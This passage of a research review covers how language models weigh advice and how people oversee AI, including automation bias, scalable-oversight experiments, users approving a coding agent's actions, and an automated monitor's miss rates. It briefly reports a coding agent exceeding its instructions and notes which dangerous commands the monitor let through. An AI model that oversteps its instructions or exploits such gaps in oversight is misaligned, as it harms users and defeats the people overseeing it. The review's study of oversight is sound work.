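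Each model first answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy as closely as possible. A second prompt repeated the question and added advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

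The experiment also varied whether the second prompt showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike a person, who would remember the first answer, these models could see it only if the prompt included it. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

When Gemma 3 12B received no advice and its first answer was hidden, its average confidence in that answer almost exactly matched its accuracy. When the answer was visible, the model's confidence was 21 percentage points too high, although it had no new information, and it never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias.

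Opposing advice had far too much influence. An ideal observer should switch whenever its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time if its confidence was below a certain level. The table compares that level with the ideal observer's threshold.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
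|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the clearest evidence of error. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its answer should be given no weight.

The next table shows how the models responded to advice. The weight, measured with the first answer hidden, is the change in a model's confidence divided by the change an ideal observer would make. The last two columns show how many percentage points the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal after opposing advice.

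| Model | Switched after opposing advice: answer hidden | Switched after opposing advice: answer visible | Weight of opposing advice | Weight of supporting advice | Confidence error: answer hidden | Confidence error: answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 | −30.0 | +8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 | −33.8 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 | −31.2 | −25.0 |
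| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – | – | – |

The researchers had no access to o1-preview's probabilities, and they could not analyse the DeepSeek model further because it did not follow the advice. Gemma 3 12B still gave opposing advice twice the ideal weight when its first answer was visible, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing that answer.

With the answer visible, the two biases nearly cancelled out in Gemma 3 27B, and its final confidence was on average less than a percentage point from the ideal. Judged by that average alone, the model would look like an excellent Bayesian. Showing GPT-4o the answer almost eliminated changes of mind when there was no advice, but the model still changed its answer in most cases when the advice opposed it.

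The weights are ratios of probabilities, so they are not update slopes. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, a change in log-odds about 2.3 times the required one.

This scale also exaggerates the contrast between opposing and supporting advice, because confidence cannot rise above 100%. If the same adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise from 80% to 90%. If the model overreacted by a factor of 2.3 in log-odds, its confidence would rise to about 97%, a weight of 1.6 on this scale. The observed weights for supporting advice are lower, at about 1.1 to 1.3, which suggests that some of the asymmetry is real, but it is smaller than the table implies.

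### What might decide the direction

Further experiments by Kumaran and colleagues tested why a model changed its answer less often when that answer was visible. Simple copying did not explain the bias, because on a task where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers had inserted but only 8.8% of its own visible answers. The model was also not just favouring text in the prompt over facts learned in training, because the bias was equally strong with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt. The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another language model. The tested model then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

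How far a model revises an answer therefore depends on whose answer it is, at least when the model can see the answer. It is unknown whether the same is true of a prior probability, because none of these studies compared a belief of 80% that a model already held with a prior of 80% supplied in the prompt. Akke and colleagues came closest by removing the chemical knowledge that a prior could be based on, and the models overreacted with or without it.

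How far a model revises a belief may also depend on the kind of evidence. Models gave too much weight to another model's opinion and too little to an opponent's moves, but they also overreacted to experimental results, so they do not always underreact to data. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models defer to others, but note that simple deference should make a model overweight agreement as much as disagreement. A direct test would give a model the same signal with the same 70% reliability, described once as an instrument reading and once as an opinion.

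The evidence that models update less as an interaction gets longer is more direct, because Sobotka and colleagues measured the same models round by round and saw their updates shrink. But by later rounds, the prompts are also longer and the models' existing beliefs stronger. Giving a model one summary of the first nine moves, followed by the tenth move, would help show whether the number of rounds itself matters.

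The strength of the evidence may also matter. Akke and colleagues cite earlier card-drawing experiments in which both people and language models overreacted to weak signals, while people underreacted to strong ones. Gemma 3 12B's response to advice no better than a coin toss fits the pattern of overreacting to weak signals.

Agarwal and colleagues think GPT-4o likely abandoned its prior because of instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The study by Imran and colleagues fits this explanation, since its pretrained-only models revised too little and all its overreacting models had been through post-training. But the models whose updates shrank during the games were also instruction-tuned, and Sobotka and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour in versions that were not. Instruction tuning therefore does not always lead to overreaction, and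 the shrinking updates do not seem to depend on it.

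## People who correct an AI's recommendations

Language models gave far too much weight to opposing advice in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. People face a similar decision when they have to accept or change an answer that an AI system recommends. Annotators check labels that a program has proposed, doctors consult a chatbot about a diagnosis, and soldiers may soon get advice on whether an aircraft is hostile.

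People who correct an AI's recommendations can show automation bias in two ways. They may follow a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, or miss something because the system did not flag it. The experiments below mainly measure the first.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved a person with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (recommendation − initial estimate)

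Suppose an overseer estimates that a repair will cost 200 euros, the AI recommends 300, and the overseer settles on 240. The overseer has moved 40 of the 100 euros towards the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.4. The weight is 0 if the overseer ignores the recommendation and 1 if they adopt it.

As with a credible anchor, the right weight depends on how reliable the AI is compared with the overseer. If their errors are independent and unbiased, and the AI's errors have a quarter of the variance of the overseer's, the best weight is 0.8. An overseer who gives such an AI a weight of 0.4 relies on it too little. But if the repair really costs 200 euros, a weight of 0.4 turns the AI's error of 100 euros into a final error of 40 euros.

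With a yes-or-no recommendation, the overseer either switches to the AI's answer or keeps their own, so the weight in a single case is 1 or 0. If the overseer already agreed with the AI, the formula divides by zero, and the case provides no information about the AI's influence.

Agreeing with an AI is not an error in itself. If the AI is right in 90% of cases and the overseer alone would be right in 70%, accepting every recommendation gives the overseer 90% accuracy. In records of ordinary work, frequent agreement could mean that people accept everything or that they check carefully and find few mistakes. To tell these apart, researchers need recommendations they know to be wrong, in cases where the overseer could have found the mistake. They also need correct recommendations, because someone who rejects everything would reject all the wrong ones too.

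### The effort of making a correction

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each accompanied by a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

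The researchers randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The figures for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

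Participants who had to enter the correct value called fewer figures wrong. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), although the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors and suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that reporting an error creates no extra work for the person who finds it.

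Reluctance to do extra work could explain both changes, because people would then report an error only when they felt fairly sure. The requirement may also have helped some participants, since someone who has to look up the right figure may find that the one they suspected was correct.

The other two changes made no meaningful difference. Participants who had just seen three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than those who had seen three correct ones, and the bonus did not improve accuracy.

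Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A person who doesn't know the rules will find the AI's figure in the table and accept it, and might well have chosen the same figure without any AI. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not tell how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused.

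### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. In the researchers' analysis, attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did.

Only 1,230 of the participants completed the survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. Sceptical people may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables, so making someone more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

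The high share of wrong figures also favoured sceptics. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong figures and rejects 35% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 25%. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, the sceptic's expected accuracy is 68% and the enthusiast's 66%. If only one figure in ten is wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to about 66% and the enthusiast's rises to about 74%. The scepticism that helped in this experiment could reduce accuracy with a more reliable AI, although sceptics would still catch more of the AI's errors.

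### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart and their readiness to say "yes". Suppose a forensic examiner has to decide whether pairs of fingerprints match. True matches look more similar to the examiner on average, but some non-matches look more similar than some true matches, so the examiner needs a threshold of similarity above which to declare a match.

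Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of pair, in standard deviations. The decision threshold, or criterion, written c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of true matches that the examiner accepts, and the false alarm rate F, the share of non-matches that the examiner accepts:

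d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. The examiner says "yes" readily when c is negative and demands strong evidence before saying "yes" when c is positive.

| Examiner | True matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the pairs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
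| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 81% |
| Strict | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 81% |

The two examiners are equally accurate and equally able to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. But the lenient examiner would wrongly link 31 of every 100 non-matching pairs, while the strict one would wrongly link only 7. A study that reported only accuracy would not show this difference.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants saw 16 words, some of which suggested false themes, and judged whether a given theme was present. They completed ten trials with feedback and then ten without. For the AI's help, the researchers used answers that GPT-4 had generated beforehand and set their accuracy at 70%.

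One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation: one saw it by itself, one saw it with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one saw it with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but saw no recommendation.

| Form of help | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
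| Recommendation and exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools only | −0.09 (not significant) |

Participants who saw recommendations accepted themes more readily, and the explanation was associated with the largest shift. Benk and Miller found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy or sensitivity. They call the shift a hidden bias because it changes which errors people make but not how many.

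It is less clear whether the shift made people's judgements worse. The baseline c was 1.16, so people without AI were already very reluctant to accept a theme. Someone with that threshold and a d′ of 1 would accept about 25% of the themes that were present and 5% of those that were not. Lowering c by 0.19 raises these figures to about 32% and 7%. This would be a small improvement if themes were present half of the time and both kinds of error were equally bad. It would be harmful if wrongly accepting a theme were much worse than wrongly rejecting one, as it is when an analyst accuses a suspect.

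The lower threshold may not mean that people judged the words differently. If the AI recommended "yes" more often than unaided participants answered "yes", copying some of its answers would lower the measured threshold. Calculating c separately for positive and negative recommendations would help detect copying, which should make people more willing to say "yes" after a positive recommendation and less willing after a negative one.

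The advantage of withholding recommendations is also uncertain. The threshold fell by 0.10 more with a recommendation alone than with exploration tools alone, but the reported standard errors were 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. Decisions also took longer with the tools, at 48.5 seconds each compared with 28.9 with a recommendation alone.

Beck and colleagues' correction requirement raised the threshold for reporting an error. Participants became less likely to say that the AI was wrong, both when it was wrong and when it was right.

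### Cadets and the general public

Neither of these experiments recorded people's judgements before they saw the advice, so neither shows whether a particular person changed a correct answer to a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared two groups who did give an answer first. The first was 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in 2025. The second was 702 members of the public from nine countries, who took part in 2022. To match the cadets, this second group included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

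Under time pressure, participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could confirm or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

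| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Classed as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The general public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%, but these percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was correct. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice, so it is a better measure of how often people followed such advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and performance in practice rounds.

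The similar rates of rejecting correct advice do not show that nearly half of good advice was wasted, or that the two groups were equally averse to it. The count of rejections probably includes rounds in which a cadet had agreed with the AI from the start and so had no answer to change. Otherwise, if about half of the AI's recommendations were correct, the cadets would have rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or almost 90%.

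The cadets' advantage on wrong advice is more convincing, but military training may not be the cause. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The general public identified 52%, about as many as they would have by guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice performance should account for some of this difference in skill, but only as well as a few practice rounds can measure it. The groups also differed in nationality and were tested three years apart, a period in which chatbots became common. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

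Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, but the description had almost no effect on members of the public. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made no significant difference in either group. The errors may therefore reflect how people respond to advice in general more than anything specific to automation.

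### Physicians with wrong advice from a language model

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of physicians in Pakistan who could consult ChatGPT-4o. All participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians, who each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could see the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

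Three reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

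Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered the average score on them by about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the model, and NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service, reports that about 70% of each group consulted it. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger.

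However, the trial compared wrong advice with unaltered advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap may be help that the group given wrong advice never received. Suppose physicians working alone would score 65% on a case, correct advice raises this to 85%, and wrong advice lowers it to 57%. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 28 points, but the wrong advice did only 8 points of harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so it does some harm beyond the loss of correct advice.

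The physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after training in AI, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it could not measure how much the training helped. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

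A later trial tested a more specific warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of assessments by three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

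The ratings gave the physicians new evidence about which recommendations to doubt, so the improvement does not show that a general reminder to be careful would work. The other models may also be better at spotting errors that researchers inserted than errors that language models make. If the models learned the same error, all of them might rate a wrong recommendation highly.

Evidence from actual clinics is less alarming but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the trial did not deliberately include wrong recommendations, so it does not show how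 physicians would have responded to them.

### Experts doing their own kind of task

A doctor diagnosing patients has more knowledge and more reason to be careful than someone doing an unfamiliar task online for a small payment. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this difference explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. They counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Most of the nine used online workers or gave experts tasks unlike their usual work, but three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias.

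The pattern is suggestive, but the count is weak evidence for a general rule. The survey's subgroups for the nine positive studies add up to ten. Counting studies also ignores their size, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Many of the studies with online workers asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference.

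Radiologists are a clear exception. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings with a correct suggestion | Correct readings with a wrong suggestion |
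|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but they still gave the correct rating less than half of the time, on a task from their own profession. Experience reduced the effect, which supports part of Ziadeh and Knoche's argument, but the results also show that doing familiar work does not reliably protect experts.

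In Benk and Miller's study, participants who knew more about the task were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (higher sensitivity), but their knowledge did not predict their threshold for saying "yes". An expert may therefore still become readier to say "yes" after a recommendation. The participants were not professionals, however, so the result may not extend to people with years of training.

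### Judging before seeing the advice

An overseer who sees the AI's recommendation first may look mainly for reasons to accept it. One remedy is to have the overseer record a judgement before seeing the recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from earlier studies that showing the recommendation first increases reliance on it, and that forming a view beforehand can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions.

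Answering before seeing an AI's advice does not prevent automation bias. Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' experiment answered first, and participants from the general public still gave way to wrong advice in an estimated 18.2% of the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show whether that group's figure would have been higher.

Recording a judgement first could also make people hold on to it too firmly. The language model Gemma 3 12B changed its answer much less often when its earlier answer was visible, and participants in the aircraft experiment also saw a reminder of their first answer. If the procedure only makes people less willing to switch, they will reject more wrong advice but also more good advice. It would then be helpful when the AI is often wrong but harmful when it is usually right.

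A fair test would randomly assign overseers to judge each case before or after seeing the AI's recommendation, with the same mix of correct and wrong recommendations in both groups. Better sensitivity would mean catching more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers. The test should also record how long each judgement takes, since an overseer who judges every case independently still does most of the work the AI was supposed to do.

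## People who check the answers and actions of an AI that is usually right

An overseer can judge every case before seeing the AI's answer only if they can do the work themselves, and often they can't. A manager who can't program may have to approve a program, and someone with no legal training may have to decide whether to rely on an AI's reading of a contract. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for procedures that let a weaker judge, such as a person, reliably evaluate the work of a stronger AI system.

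Any such procedure has to do better than accepting everything, which matches the AI's accuracy with no effort but never catches an error.

### Questioning a chatbot

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on this problem. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They stated a probability for each answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and stated their probabilities again. They could not use any other source. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

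The participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The final figure was significantly below the chatbot's own accuracy of 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its direct answers.

GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants gave the right answer in 72 of them (37.5%). Their overall accuracy implies that they also answered correctly in about 82% of the 576 cases where GPT-3.5 was right. They therefore avoided 72 of its errors but rejected about 100 of its correct answers.

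Skilful questioning explains only some of those 72 successes. In 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, a forbidden outside source or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both.

Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both answers. They moved less toward its direct answer than the others did and, in an exploratory analysis, were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit. Their probability estimates were less accurate, as measured by Brier scores, probably because they were less confident in a chatbot that was usually right.

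### Checking an answer online

The participants had spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, with nothing to check the chatbot against. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. They worked over several weeks and could search the web. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 had written a reasoned answer to each question, and 36 of its answers were right.

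Participants stated their probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Ten other people did the research without any help from AI.

| Source of the final answer | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
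|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| People with GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| People without AI | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions did not significantly change accuracy overall. They lowered it slightly among the first 67 participants, but not among the 39 who took part later and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The questions may have been poor. For the 12 cases in which GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged only 28 of its 72 research questions likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

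Online research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, when it should have lowered their confidence in those. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 answers a 75% chance of being right, and 75 of them are. If research gives the correct verdict on 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, it will support 60 of the 75 right answers and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge's confidence should then rise to 92% for the 65 supported answers and fall to 43% for the other 35. Average confidence in the wrong answers would fall from 75% to 53%.

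Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or weigh evidence in favour of a view one already holds. A participant who found support for any of GPT-4's claims may have counted it in favour of the conclusion. That is plausible, but everyone saw the same 12 wrong answers, and the web may mislead most people on some of those questions. To separate the explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to research the same questions with or without seeing GPT-4's answer. If seeing the answer causes the bias, only those who saw it should become more confident in the wrong option.

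### What the best judges did

Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Anyone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Scores varied less among the people who saw those answers, which suggests that seeing them raised the scores of weaker participants and lowered those of stronger ones. But the group without AI had only ten people, recruited separately, so they may differ from the rest by chance.

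Recchia and colleagues tried to learn from the two best judges by turning their screen recordings into written logs. One published log begins with a participant looking up the two Lojban words that distinguished the possible translations and opening a dictionary entry, then continues for more than 220 steps. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 such logs, but the resulting research did not help GPT-4o do better than when it answered directly.

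Successful judges in the chatbot experiment often looked for contradictions. The instructions recommended asking about specific facts and restarting the conversation, because the chatbot tended to defend its earlier mistakes. This method depends on the AI being inconsistent, so it would not catch an AI that is consistently wrong or that conceals its errors competently.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning on 72 new questions. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9% when it imitated one person whose conversations were unusually long. But this was the best of 192 results on a small set of questions, so chance may explain part of the gain. That person's long conversations may also have led GPT-3.5 to reason at greater length.

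An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, since people with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had held shorter conversations. They suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the AI does not. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not show that questioning the chatbot did harm.

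### Why rare errors are hard to catch

In both experiments, a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong. Errors are probably much rarer when an AI system asks permission for hundreds of routine actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong, and a reviewer flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The reviewer catches 6 errors, misses 4 and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in nine is correct. If 250 of the actions were wrong, the same reviewer would catch 150 errors and raise about 38 false alarms, so four flags in five would be correct.

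The next table compares this reviewer with three others who face the same 1,000 actions.

| Reviewer | Actions approved | Errors caught | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99.0% | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Flags 60% of wrong and 5% of right actions | 94.4% | 6 | About 50 | 94.6% |
| Rejects as many actions at random | 94.4% | Fewer than 1 | About 55 | 93.5% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |

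When an AI is usually right, approving everything gives more correct decisions than careful but imperfect review. Careful review is still better if missing an error does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might if the action deletes a company's data. But an overseer who learns from experience will find that their suspicions are usually wrong, and may reasonably demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything.

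A high approval rate does not by itself show bias, and neither does frequent agreement with recommendations. Even a perfect reviewer approves 99% of these actions, and the careful reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate.

### How often users approve a coding agent's actions

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic put the share of requests that users accept at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users let some commands run without a request, and the approval rate covers only the requests that remain, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that users became less careful.

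Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they don't approve every plan by reflex. But a user may reject a plan only to change a detail, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of scrutiny.

New users approve all of an AI agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about Anthropic's usage data. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each action to watching and interrupting. But automatic approval removes the chance to refuse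 a request, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions users stopped.

Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of those actions may have been harmless, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

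Some requests for approval are hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any command. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% of participants checked the file named in a request and 25.2% focused on the command or title, but neither check would reveal what such a script does.

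### Measuring detection with a planted error

Anthropic measured detection directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. That rate is higher than the 3% of requests that ordinary users reject, so the testers were probably not refusing at random.

The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but testers who received that many requests may have differed from the others, for example by approving more quickly. The testers also knew they were in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support making an automated check the default, so independent replication would be valuable.

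The test cannot show how much of the problem came from errors being rare, because no group saw many dangerous commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a task with frequent errors. People without software backgrounds supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of those 7. This is consistent with frequent errors being easier to catch, but the two studies differed in their participants, tasks and kinds of error.

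Planting errors might also train reviewers to stay alert, but Anthropic's test did not measure this because each tester saw only one dangerous command. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who had just seen three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors. Feedback on missed errors might produce a different result.

### Rules and automated checks

Yan tested whether people would supervise better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

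Participants in the group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Yet participants in all conditions reported a strong sense of control. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the group with rules. Some participants may also have welcomed an action that Yan counted as unwanted, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved.

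The automated check that Anthropic made the default is a language model that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the planted commands that the testers saw. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that it would have let the other 11% through.

Earlier results from real use were somewhat less favourable. The check, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At those rates, it would catch about 8 of the 10 errors in the example above and raise only 4 false alarms. But the test left out errors that nobody had noticed, because an employee had either refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also acknowledged that the check is arguably a step backwards for users who review every action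 carefully.

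## How people revise their beliefs about an AI's reliability

How closely someone should check an AI depends on how often they expect it to be wrong. People form that expectation partly from experience with the AI, but experience helps only if they revise their beliefs by the right amount. Some experiments have found that people revise too little, and others have found that they abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

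### A belief worth ten observations

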